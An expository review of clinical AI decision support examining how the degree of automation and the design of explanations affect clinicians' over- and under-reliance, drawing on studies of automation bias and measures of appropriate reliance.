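# Matching Automation and Explanation in Clinical AI Decision Support

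## Clinical decision support, explanations and reliance

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician information or advice about preventing, diagnosing or treating illness in a particular patient. ONC's *Clinical Decision Support*, a page from the US federal office for health information technology, lists what such software needs: medical knowledge that a computer can use, information about the patient, and a system that combines the two in real time. The category extends beyond AI to reminders, summaries of a patient's record, and order sets, which are standard bundles of tests and drugs for one condition.

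Four kinds of clinical decision support (CDS) are common in research on how clinicians use advice. A drug-interaction alert appears when a clinician prescribes a drug that may interact harmfully with something else the patient takes, and the clinician either removes the drug or overrides the alert. A risk score is a number that software computes from the health record, such as the chance that a hospital patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An image reader marks a suspicious area on a mammogram or a polyp in live colonoscopy video, or assigns a whole image to a diagnostic category. An assistant built on a large language model (LLM), which generates text, answers typed questions in sentences, so it can give a diagnosis and reasons for it.

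These tools differ in their degree of automation, which is how much the software does of the work of gathering evidence, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Researchers have developed several scales for this. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a system at the highly automated end that screens people with diabetes for eye disease and returns a result without a specialist reading the images.

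Clinical AI is now in routine use. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI running inside the electronic health record, up from 66% a year earlier, according to ONC. LLM assistants have spread much faster. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* summarises a study of OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions, in which monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026 and just over half of queries concerned clinical decisions. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* notes that the company supplied the data and employs three of the study's co-authors. Physicians are still more likely to report using AI to summarise research and standards of care (39%) than to assist diagnosis (17%), according to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented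 Intelligence*.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a clinician's attitude to a tool, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, while reliance is what the clinician does with the tool's advice, which they have to measure by observing behaviour. Researchers have often treated the two as the same. Wong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, trace much of the current thinking to a 1995 model of trust between people in organisations, which defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions whether or not one can monitor them. By this definition, a clinician who trusts a tool is willing to act on its recommendation without being able to check it fully, because he or she expects the tool to be competent, follow sound procedures and serve the patient's interests. In the model, trust leads to reliance, but risk and circumstances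 also affect what people do.

So the two can come apart. A junior doctor who doubts an alert system may still obey it at three in the morning, because an override requires a typed reason. A consultant who rates the same system highly on a questionnaire may click past its alerts all day. Survey figures hint at the same gap: in a 2026 Elsevier survey of 2,757 doctors and nurses, which Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* reports, 49% used AI at work while only 37% called AI tools trustworthy. Some clinicians, then, must be using tools that they do not call trustworthy. (Using a tool at work is a looser thing than following its advice about a patient, so the survey cannot measure reliance itself.)

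Clinicians over-rely on a decision aid when they follow wrong advice, and under-rely when they reject correct advice. A radiologist over-relies, for example, by accepting an image reader's "benign" label on a mammogram that shows a cancer. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on judgement in nursing, describes a ward nurse who receives her third sepsis alert of the night for patients who look stable to her. After weeks of false alarms, she dismisses such alerts by reflex, which is under-reliance if one of those patients does have sepsis.

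Both definitions depend on whether the advice was correct, so counting how often clinicians agree with a tool reveals little. Sánchez reviews an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Across 38,455 hospital stays, only 12% of the model's alerts were correct. A nurse who dismissed every alert would be right about 88 times in 100 and under-rely the other 12 times, while a nurse who acted on every alert would over-rely 88 times. Both policies are poor because neither nurse can tell the correct alerts from the false ones. Researchers therefore score reliance on correct and incorrect advice separately, with measures such as relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

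### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. Human-factors researchers first studied it largely in aviation and process control. They call acting on the system's wrong advice a commission error and missing a problem it fails to flag an omission error.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, produced both errors in one experiment. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine written cases on a simulated system. Each case included one drug that was plainly unsafe for that patient. The software gave no alerts in three cases, flagged the unsafe drug in another three, and flagged a safe drug instead of the unsafe one in the remaining three.

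| Alerts | Students missed the unsafe drug | Students withheld the safe comparison drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% of cases | 7.4% of cases |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped a great deal, since students working without the software missed about half of the unsafe drugs. Wrong alerts made students do worse than they did with no software. The 8.3% reflects under-reliance, because those students saw a correct alert and overrode it. These errors occurred even though the researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference, which they could open from the alert itself. Interrupting the students, or giving them longer and more complicated cases, made no measurable difference. However, the participants were students and no patient was at risk, so the percentages don't show how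 often qualified doctors make these errors on a ward.

People who read medical images make omission errors too. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 stored examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the software and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many examinations that the software got wrong, but the drop is large.

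Karraz and Shahin (2026) argue in *MDEF-AI* that misplaced reassurance from a missing alert deserves a separate name, "AI omission trust", because the usual remedies do not address it. They imagine a chest X-ray tool that detects 95% of lung nodules. When the tool flags a nodule, a hospital can require the radiologist to write down an independent assessment before seeing the finding. When the tool misses a nodule and returns "no findings", nothing triggers that step, and the incident record later shows only that a radiologist overlooked something. They offer no data for this, and the remedy could work better than they suggest, since a hospital could require an independent assessment of every image, flagged or not. The standard definition of automation bias also already covers omission errors. But their example does show a limit on explanations, because when software raises no alert, there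 is usually nothing on the screen to explain.

### How a trained model reaches an output

A traditional drug alert runs on rules that people wrote. If the patient takes warfarin and the doctor orders aspirin, the software displays a warning about bleeding. A clinician who disagrees can find the rule and see why it does not fit the patient.

Developers build a trained model from many past cases with known answers, such as mammograms with their biopsy results, rather than writing its rule by hand. The model is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers, often millions of them. In training, a computer runs a case through the formula, compares the result with the known answer, changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times over the whole collection. The software then runs a new patient's data through the finished formula and gets a result such as 0.83.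 A threshold set by the developer or hospital determines whether that number triggers an alert.

In older models, people chose the inputs, such as age, heart rate and a few laboratory values, so the formula was at least partly readable. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* that a deep learning network, which has many layers, instead learns its own features from raw or nearly raw data, and that this is the main reason for its success with images and physiological signals. It is also why the network is much harder to read. An engineer can print every number in it, but no single number stands for "irregular margin" or "rising lactate", and the effect of each depends on thousands of others. Training can also tie the output to an accident of the data, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images, and the model would still appear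 highly accurate when tested at that hospital.

An LLM is trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word, and it builds an answer one such piece at a time. It can write out reasons for a diagnosis, but it generates them in the same way as the rest of its answer, with no guarantee that they describe the computation that produced the diagnosis. Baydili and colleagues warn that fluent output can leave out critical alternatives or convey unjustified certainty.

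### Explaining an output and describing a model

Here, an explanation is anything a tool shows with an output to indicate why it produced that output or how far to believe it. It may be a heatmap (colouring over the regions of an image that most influenced the prediction), a list of the laboratory values that raised a risk score, a few similar past cases, a confidence figure, or a paragraph of reasoning with citations. A separate procedure typically computes heatmaps and lists of influential values after the model has made its prediction. Sánchez points out that such explanations only approximate what the model did. Small changes to the input can alter them, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

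Information about the model as a whole covers what the developers trained it to predict, on which patients, how often it is right and for whom it works badly. This information stays the same from one patient to the next, and a clinician cannot reconstruct it from individual outputs. The Epic Sepsis Model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in the outside evaluation. Hospitals had been using it routinely without anyone recognising this, because clinicians see alerts one patient at a time.

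A clearer example in Sánchez's review is a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care, using past health spending as a stand-in for illness. The health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients. When the researchers who audited it simulated a version with a direct measure of illness, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. If the original algorithm had come with a perfectly faithful explanation of each score, a doctor looking at one patient's low score would have seen a list of true facts about that patient's past care. Nothing in the list would have looked wrong, because the fault was in what the developers had chosen to predict.

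Conversely, knowing that 12% of a tool's alerts are correct does not tell the nurse whether the alert for her current patient is correct. She needs the description of the model to decide how much attention its alerts deserve in general, and an explanation of the alert to decide about this patient. In its guidance on decision support software, the US Food and Drug Administration asks for both kinds of information.

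### What automation leaves for the explanation to do

The practical question is how to choose the degree of automation and the explanation together so that clinicians can tell good advice from bad and accept or reject it accordingly.

When a tool only directs attention, the clinician can review its output easily. An endoscopist who sees a box around a possible polyp looks at the spot and decides. When a tool delivers a conclusion, the clinician may never have worked through the evidence, and Sánchez hypothesizes that checking a diagnosis then takes much the same reasoning as reaching one unaided. The hypothesis is meant partly to explain a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, an LLM that OpenAI released in 2023. Physicians with the model scored 76% and physicians without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the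 physicians gained so little from the model. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, cites an interview-based study in intensive care which suggested that higher automation may leave clinicians "out of the loop" and less able to detect a system's errors, but the review found little research that had tested this.

The more a tool does, the less the clinician has to work from, and the more the clinician's review depends on whatever explanation comes with the output. This is a risk because an explanation can also persuade a clinician to accept an error. A heatmap over a plausible patch of lung, or a well-written paragraph that reaches the wrong diagnosis, may make the mistake harder to spot than a label alone would. Sánchez considers the evidence for this only suggestive.

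An explanation should therefore be judged by whether clinicians who see it accept more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. If they accept more of both, the explanation has made the tool more persuasive without making clinicians better at judging it. Distinguishing these results requires an experiment that deliberately includes wrong advice. Researchers can hardly do this in the care of real patients, so most such experiments use written cases or stored images.

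## Degrees of automation, from showing evidence to acting alone

Much of the research on degrees of automation builds on *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It offers a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far, in any industry. The model divides work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, software might draw attention to an abnormal reading, combine several readings into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, and run the pump that delivers the drug.

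At each stage, the software can do more or less of the work. The best-known scale, which Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, has ten levels and deals mainly with choosing and acting. Near the bottom, the software offers a set of options. At level 4 it suggests a single option, and at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At the next level it acts unless someone vetoes the action in time, and at level 10 it acts without consulting anyone.

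The stages are largely independent. Software can make a diagnosis with no human input and leave the treatment entirely to a physician, or it can choose a treatment automatically after a physician makes the diagnosis. Researchers say a tool has a higher "degree of automation" if it automates the same stage more fully or also automates a later stage.

This gives only a ranking, not a measurement, and some pairs of tools cannot be ranked at all. Suppose one tool diagnoses eye disease from a photograph by itself but has no role in treatment, while another lists three possible drugs after the doctor enters a diagnosis. The first automates more of diagnosis and the second more of treatment, so neither is more automated overall. Airlines had a similar problem. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) quotes a report for the US aviation regulator,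 which found that several airlines had adopted a fixed hierarchy of automation levels and later dropped it because pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that don't fit a single order. Hospital software can combine functions too, so it is safer to describe what a tool does at each stage than to give the whole product one level.

### One antibiotic tool in six designs

A 74-year-old woman arrives at a hospital with a fever and a kidney infection. The laboratory needs about two days to grow the bacterium and test which drugs kill it, but the doctor has to choose an antibiotic now. The choice depends on her allergies, her kidney function, the bacteria found in her earlier samples and local rates of resistance. A drug that kills many kinds of bacteria is more likely to work for her, but heavy use of such drugs breeds resistance that harms later patients. Software could help in at least six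 ways.

| Design | What the software does | What the doctor still does | What an explanation has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Gathers test results, allergies, past samples and local resistance rates on one screen | Interprets them, chooses a drug, writes the order | The source and date of each item, and which records the software could not reach |
| Risk estimate | Calculates the chance that the infection resists each common drug | Weighs that chance against side effects and the severity of the illness, chooses, orders | Which findings raised or lowered the estimate, and how often such estimates prove right in similar patients |
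| Option list | Offers three suitable drugs | Compares them or picks something else, orders | The rule for including a drug, how the three differ, and why an obvious alternative is missing |
| Recommendation | Names one drug | Accepts or rejects it, orders | Why this drug beats the runner-up, what the choice trades off, and which facts would change it |
| Prepared order | Fills in the drug, dose, route and duration | Checks and signs | The case for the drug, plus the basis for every field in the order |
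| Automatic order | Places the order | Learns of it afterwards and can cancel it | Prompt notice of the order and the reasons for it, a way to stop it, and a record for later audit |

Suppose that the latest kidney test in the record is three days old and the patient's kidneys have worsened since. A normal dose of some antibiotics would now be too high. With the display, the doctor sees the date next to the result and may repeat the test. With the prepared order, she sees a dose calculated from the old result, but nothing on the screen prompts her to check the result's age unless an explanation mentions it. In the more automated designs, much of the information an explanation has to supply is what the doctor would have seen if she had done the work herself.

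Moving from a list of drugs to a single recommendation requires a value judgement. To rank one drug above the others, someone has to decide how much extra resistance in future patients is worth accepting for a better chance of curing the current one. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical article on AI decision support, argues that systems which recommend a course of action have to presuppose value judgements. The explanation has to state the judgement about resistance outright, because a list of the patient's influential laboratory values would not reveal it. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance also treats single recommendations separately from lists of options. Descriptive tools can favour some goals over others too, according to *Owning Decisions*. The developers of the risk estimate, for example, chose to predict resistance and not kidney damage.

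When the software places the order itself, an explanation comes too late to inform the decision. It can only help someone notice and reverse a mistake, which matters most for tools that act without a clinician.

### What more automation does to performance

In 2014 Linda Onnasch led a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task, in fields such as aviation and process control. The meta-analysis tested whether more automation helps people while it works and hurts them more when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this pattern the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

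Few of the experiments had published effect sizes, so the researchers worked with rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other and 0 when they are unrelated. The averages were as follows.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
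|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to go with better routine performance and a lighter workload, but worse performance when people had to take over. Tau measures how consistently results moved in one direction, not how many extra mistakes people made.

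The losses were sharpest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this step, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers' explanation is that people who choose an action themselves keep track of the situation and so are better prepared to take over. In the antibiotic example, this step falls between the risk estimate and the option list. The −0.90 is less reliable than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and her colleague Dietrich Manzey co-authored both.

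These results are also difficult to apply to clinical advice because "breakdown" in the meta-analysis meant that the automation stopped and people did the task by hand. A clinical tool can also fail by giving a wrong answer while appearing to work normally. The meta-analysis counted the resulting commission and omission errors as signs of lost awareness. The finding on awareness is the most relevant to over-reliance, but it is one of the weaker ones, since five experiments found a loss of awareness with more automation, four found no effect and two found a gain.

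The meta-analysis did not find the optimum that some earlier researchers had hoped for, a medium degree of automation that gives most of the benefit with little risk. Each increase in automation seemed to add some risk. In the medical literature, Wong and colleagues credit Parasuraman and colleagues with reporting an inverted-U relationship, in which trust peaks at a moderate level of automation. The original paper sets out a framework and contains no such finding, so it is not evidence that clinicians trust moderately automated tools the most.

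NASA teaches in a set of training slides that transparency can reduce the greater problems that follow when highly automated systems fail, because it supports situation awareness. This is plausible, and much work on explaining clinical AI is based on the same assumption. Onnasch's team checked whether losses were smaller in experiments where displays showed the automation's workings more clearly. They found no relationship, but they had too few experiments to rule one out.

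### How far the results carry over to medicine

Fourteen of the 18 experiments tested students. Jamieson and Skraaning looked separately at the other four, which tested military personnel, air traffic controllers and airline pilots, and found little of the overall pattern. More automation improved routine performance in one of the four, worsened it in another and made no difference in two. Three measured awareness of the situation, and none found an effect. Only one, with air traffic controllers, tested performance after a breakdown, and it found no loss. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that researchers should consider no longer using levels of automation to predict performance in complex work.

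Jamieson and Skraaning then published their own experiment, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed nuclear crews followed realistic procedures in a full simulator of a power plant, with software that automated the procedures to different degrees. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and they handled failures equally well at every degree.

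Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. In the simulator, a valve in the plant failed while the software that supported the crews kept working, and one would expect good support software to help people deal with a broken valve. The measure of awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not what their current values were, so an operator could score well from general knowledge of the plant. Each condition had only eight crews, and the crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop with more automation. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has settled whether the lumberjack effect holds for experts doing real work.

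The objection about the valve seems right. In medicine, the equivalent of the broken valve is a patient who deteriorates while the monitoring software works correctly, and more automation may well help there. But software that recommends the wrong antibiotic is a different problem, and the nuclear study cannot show how experts would cope with it.

Medicine also differs from a control room in ways that could make matters better or worse. A plant operator supervises one continuous process and may have only seconds to take over, while a doctor choosing an antibiotic makes a separate decision for each patient and usually has time to open the record. But an operator soon sees a pressure reading go wrong, while a doctor may not learn for days that a drug was a poor choice, and the patient may recover or decline for reasons unrelated to the drug. Because of these differences, it is unwise to assume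 that an effect measured in industry will be the same size in medicine.

The degree of automation at which the danger begins may not transfer either. The drug alerts that Lyell and colleagues tested left the prescription to the student, and the prompts in the British breast-screening study left the decision to the reader. Both tools were below the supposedly dangerous level of automation, yet both led people into errors. Leaving the choice of action to the clinician may reduce over-reliance, but it does not prevent it.

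### Describing a risk or recommending an action

If clinicians follow bad recommendations too readily, a system can explain its recommendations better, or it can stop making them and show the finding on which they rest. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest test of the second remedy in health care. Its online experiment included 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical training. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and decided whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers randomly varied whether the summaries described each man as White or African-American, and as Muslim or not.

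One group decided without AI. The others received advice from a language model. The researchers had deliberately trained one version of the model to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some participants received the advice as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help"). Others saw only that the model had flagged the call for risk of violence.

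Clinicians without AI showed no measurable bias. Among clinicians given the biased model's recommendations, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for White men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. Among clinicians given flags from the same model, neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Clinical training gave little protection, since the recommendations skewed the decisions of clinicians and non-clinicians alike.

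This result is striking because the flag and the recommendation carried almost the same information. Participants had instructions to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent. A flag for violence therefore implied the same action, but participants had to make that inference themselves. Neither form of advice came with an explanation, so changing the wording alone removed the measurable bias.

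Flags also influenced clinicians less than recommendations did when the model was unbiased. A recommendation from the unbiased model to call the police multiplied the odds that clinicians did so by 2.74, while a flag from the same model multiplied them by 1.57. Flags from the biased model had no measurable effect. Clinicians may have been able to tell the good flags from the bad ones, and the researchers suggest this could be because the biased model flagged more calls overall, which may have seemed excessive. The difference could also be partly chance, because the uncertainty ranges for the two kinds of flag overlap (1.04 to 2.38 for the unbiased model and 0.57 to 1.33 for the biased one).

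The experiment measured influence and unequal treatment but did not score decisions as right or wrong, so it cannot show whether the flags reduced over-reliance more than they increased under-reliance. The cases were also short written summaries with two possible answers. In live care, a clinician could ask the caller another question and might be more tired or rushed.

### Recommending and defending, or testing the clinician's own idea

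Researchers use the term "recommend and defend" for tools that name one answer and then give reasons for it. *Can Less Be More?* (de Vries, Franke and Schrills, 2025) summarises the case against this pattern. The explanation supports only the answer the tool has already chosen, so the user may give too little thought to the alternatives. The paper also cites a study in which such systems made clinicians feel they were competing with the software, and some disengaged from it.

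In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed an alternative called evaluative AI. The user puts forward a hypothesis, and the software responds with evidence for and against it. The user can then try other hypotheses and compare them. In the antibiotic example, the doctor might enter the drug that she usually prescribes. The software would report that the drug is compatible with the patient's kidney function and recorded allergies, but that a sample from last year contained a bacterium resistant to it. She could then enter a second drug and see the evidence on that one, but the software would never recommend a drug.

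This approach is attractive because the doctor sees the evidence for and against an answer and has to weigh the two. It should help most when the model's overall conclusion would have been wrong but the evidence behind it is sound. It would help less if the evidence were faulty, for example if someone had filed last year's sample under the wrong patient. The doctor also has to think of the right hypothesis. A doctor who never considers a rare infection will never ask for the evidence on it, whereas a tool that names its best answer might have suggested it. A doctor who already strongly favours one drug may ask about that drug, read the supporting points and stop. Asking clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the AI's has some of the same advantages and problems.

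de Vries and colleagues compared the two patterns on a clinical task. Eleven physicians and ten medical students assessed X-rays of real forearm fractures in children. One version of the software recommended a diagnosis and a treatment and showed which features of the case had counted towards them. The other gave feedback on hypotheses that the participant entered. No AI model was involved: hospital specialists wrote all the outputs in advance, and in 3 of the 12 cases they put in a miscalculated displacement of the bone that led to the wrong treatment.

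The researchers tested whether the change of version affected physicians and students differently, and none of their six comparisons was statistically significant. With 21 people, only a very large difference would have been significant. On the cases with wrong advice, even the direction of the observed difference is unclear. According to the discussion, students did worse with the hypothesis-testing version, but the note under the results defines the scores in a way that implies the reverse. More importantly, the two versions differed both in how much they automated and in what they explained, so even a clear result would not have shown which change was responsible. Separating the two would take many more participants and at least four versions, one for each combination of with or without a recommendation and with or without the evidence for and against.

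### When the software fills in the work first

The prepared order in the antibiotic example is attractive because it leaves so little to do. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) examined how people's attention changes when software completes part of a task in advance. Their 18 participants read stored hospital notes, marked every mention of a symptom, disease, drug or procedure, and matched each one to a term in a medical vocabulary of more than 400,000 entries. Levy and colleagues call the participants clinicians, but 14 were third- or fourth-year medical students and the other four had graduated.

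At first the software gave no help until a participant marked a phrase, and then it listed ten possible terms for it. Participants searched beyond the list 17% of the time when it contained a correct term and more than 80% of the time when it did not. The researchers then removed the correct term from some lists where participants would have expected to find it. Searching fell to 73% on those phrases, and participants marked and labelled only 53% of them correctly, compared with 76% among people whose lists were intact. Participants had learned when the software was likely to fail, and it misled them most when it failed on phrases it normally handled well.

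In the next part of the study, some participants received notes in which the software had already marked and labelled the simpler phrases. They had to accept, change or delete each suggestion and add whatever was missing. The typical participant caught most of the wrong labels but accepted 17% of them unchanged. Ten people accepted "persistence" as the label for a patient's persistent cough, although the vocabulary defines it as mental perseverance and they could have checked the definition with one click.

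The larger problem was that participants with suggestions found fewer of the phrases the software had not marked. The typical participant with suggestions found 58% of them, compared with 74% for those without. Only three people worked without suggestions in this part, so the comparison between groups is weak, but comparing each person with their own earlier work gives a similar result. Participants who now had suggestions found on average 12% fewer of these harder phrases than before, while those who still had none found 4% more. The participants did not notice the problem, and all of them reported that the suggestions had made it easier to find the remaining phrases. One whose share fell from 63% to 37% wrote that they had made sure to double-check for unmarked parts.

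The participants were marking up old notes rather than treating patients, and they knew that nothing depended on their answers. Even so, the result fits the breast-screening study, in which readers caught fewer of the cancers that the software had missed. It also suggests that a doctor reviewing a prepared antibiotic order may well notice a wrong dose, because the dose is there to check, but may be less likely to notice that the patient also needs a second drug, because no field on the screen refers to it.

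It is not clear that explaining each suggestion would have helped. In one version, the researchers flagged labels as high or low confidence, and the flags made no noticeable difference to how often people corrected wrong labels. A flag on a suggestion also cannot draw attention to a phrase that has no suggestion. Levy and colleagues mostly propose changes to the automation. The software could hold back its suggestions until someone has gone through the note once, or it could mark phrases without labelling them, so that people still have to think about each one.

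### What lower automation costs

Choosing how much to automate is hard. A tool that does less may be safer, but it requires more time and effort from its users, who also lose some of the benefit whenever the software would have been right.

Levy and colleagues measured how suggestions affected people's speed and accuracy in labelling phrases. Participants typically took 3 seconds to label a phrase with a list of possible terms and 6 seconds without one. Those who had the unaltered lists also marked 12% more phrases, perhaps because they tired less. When the software had already marked and labelled a phrase correctly, participants accepted it more than 99% of the time, while those who worked without suggestions got 86% of the same phrases right. Dealing with a wrongly labelled suggestion took about 5 seconds longer than labelling from scratch. Whether automation saves time overall therefore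 depends heavily on how often it is right, and in this study the net saving was small.

How often must a tool be right to justify a higher degree of automation? In principle, the benefit in the cases where it is right has to exceed the harm in the cases where it is wrong. The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues gives enough figures for a rough calculation. Compared with no software, correct alerts cut missed unsafe drugs by 40.8 per 100 cases, and wrong alerts increased them by 28.7. If *p* is the share of cases in which the alerts are wrong, then the alerts reduce missed drugs overall as long as

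40.8 × (1 − *p*) > 28.7 × *p*,

which holds whenever *p* is below about 59%. On this count, even rather poor alerts are worth having.

But wrong alerts also made students withhold a safe drug in 56.9 more cases per 100, while correct alerts reduced such errors by only 2.1 per 100. If withholding a safe drug is as bad as prescribing an unsafe one, the alerts do more good than harm only when *p* is below about 33%. If withholding matters less, the limit lies between the two figures.

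The calculation assumes that people respond to an alert the same way however often the software is wrong. They probably don't, as with the nurse who dismisses her third sepsis alert of the night. The participants were also students working on simulated cases. Still, the calculation shows why no single degree of automation can be right for every tool, because the right degree depends on how often the software is wrong, how people respond when it is, and which mistakes do the most damage.

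The right degree of automation also depends on what the clinician would have done alone. An infectious disease specialist loses little if the antibiotic tool only displays resistance rates, because she can work out the rest. A junior doctor at night may not know that a patient with poor kidney function needs a smaller dose, and a tool that doesn't show its recommendation leaves him to find this out himself. Evaluative AI demands even more of him, because he has to propose each drug before he can see the evidence on it, perhaps with ten other patients waiting.

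## Measuring whether clinicians follow advice when they should

A hospital could test whether an explanation makes a tool safer by comparing clinicians' accuracy with and without the explanation, or by asking clinicians how far they trust the tool, but neither method shows whether they have become better at telling right advice from wrong. Both methods are common. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, the most common behavioural measure, and 20 collected ratings such as confidence or trust.

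Accuracy can rise simply because people follow the AI more often, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time, and a clinician has no idea which of its answers are wrong. She follows it in a share *A* of cases, in effect at random. She is right whenever she follows right advice or overrides wrong advice, so her expected accuracy is

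0.7 × *A* + 0.3 × (1 − *A*) = 0.3 + 0.4 × *A*.

If an explanation persuades the clinician to follow the AI in 75% of cases instead of 50%, her accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, even though she is no better at spotting the AI's errors. An explanation that did help her spot errors could also raise her accuracy to 60%.

Trust questionnaires predict behaviour poorly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed AI advice. Even a questionnaire that predicted this perfectly would not show whether the advice they followed was right. In an experiment by Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), people who trusted the AI more accepted more of its right advice but also gave up more of their own right answers, so a rise in trust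 could make decisions better or worse.

### Judge, see the advice, judge again

The standard experiment comes from older research on how people take advice from each other. A participant studies a case and records an answer, sees the AI's answer and any explanation, then keeps or changes the original answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed worked this way.

The first answer shows what the person would have done alone. If a radiologist and an AI both call a scan benign and the patient has cancer, the final answer looks like over-reliance, but she would have missed the cancer anyway. Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave out cases where the two were both right or both wrong at first, and calculate two measures from the rest. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the AI could correct the clinician:

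RAIR = (cases where the clinician was first wrong, the AI was right, and the clinician switched to the AI's answer) ÷ (all cases where the clinician was first wrong and the AI was right)

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the AI could mislead the clinician:

RSR = (cases where the clinician was first right, the AI was wrong, and the clinician kept the right answer) ÷ (all cases where the clinician was first right and the AI was wrong)

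Ideally, RAIR and RSR would both be 100%. It also helps to compare RAIR with 100% minus RSR, which is how often clinicians switch when the AI is wrong. If the two are equal, clinicians switch as often for wrong advice as for right advice, and there is no evidence that they can tell the two apart.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Those who saw only the AI's answer had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%. Those who also saw which words had most influenced the AI had a RAIR of 38.9% and an RSR of 69.5%. The difference in RSR could easily be chance, and the difference in RAIR only just reached statistical significance. Average trust was almost identical in the two groups (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), so trust ratings alone would have given no sign that the explanation had an effect.

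Without explanations, participants switched in 29.6% of the cases where the AI was right and 28.1% of the cases where it was wrong, so they were mostly just reluctant to change their minds. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, which seems too generous. With explanations, the figures were 38.9% and 30.6%, a small improvement in telling right advice from wrong. By comparison, physicians answering dermatology questions with a language model had a RAIR of 64.3% and an RSR of 64.6% in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026).

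### A worked example

In an invented example, clinicians judge 200 cases, first alone and then with an AI's answer. One design shows them only a prediction, and their RAIR is 50% and their RSR is 75%. The other adds a persuasive explanation to the same prediction, and their RAIR is 75% and their RSR is 25%.

| Who was right at first | Cases | Right at the end, bare prediction | Right at the end, persuasive explanation |
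|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 116 | 116 | 116 |
| Only the clinician | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| Only the AI | 44 | 22 | 33 |
| Neither | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 156 | 155 |

The table assumes that clinicians always keep their answer when they and the AI are both right, and never reach the right answer when both are wrong. Real clinicians sometimes do otherwise, for instance when a wrong suggestion makes them think of a third diagnosis that is correct.

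Clinicians are 78% accurate with the bare prediction and 77.5% accurate with the explanation, a difference that few experiments could detect. But the explanation triples the number of right answers they abandon for wrong ones, from 6 to 18. Accuracy barely changes because the explanation also raises the number of mistakes they correct, from 22 to 33. With the bare prediction, clinicians switch to the AI's answer in half of the cases where only the AI is right and a quarter of those where only they are right. With the explanation, they switch in three-quarters of both, so they no longer show any ability to tell good advice from bad.

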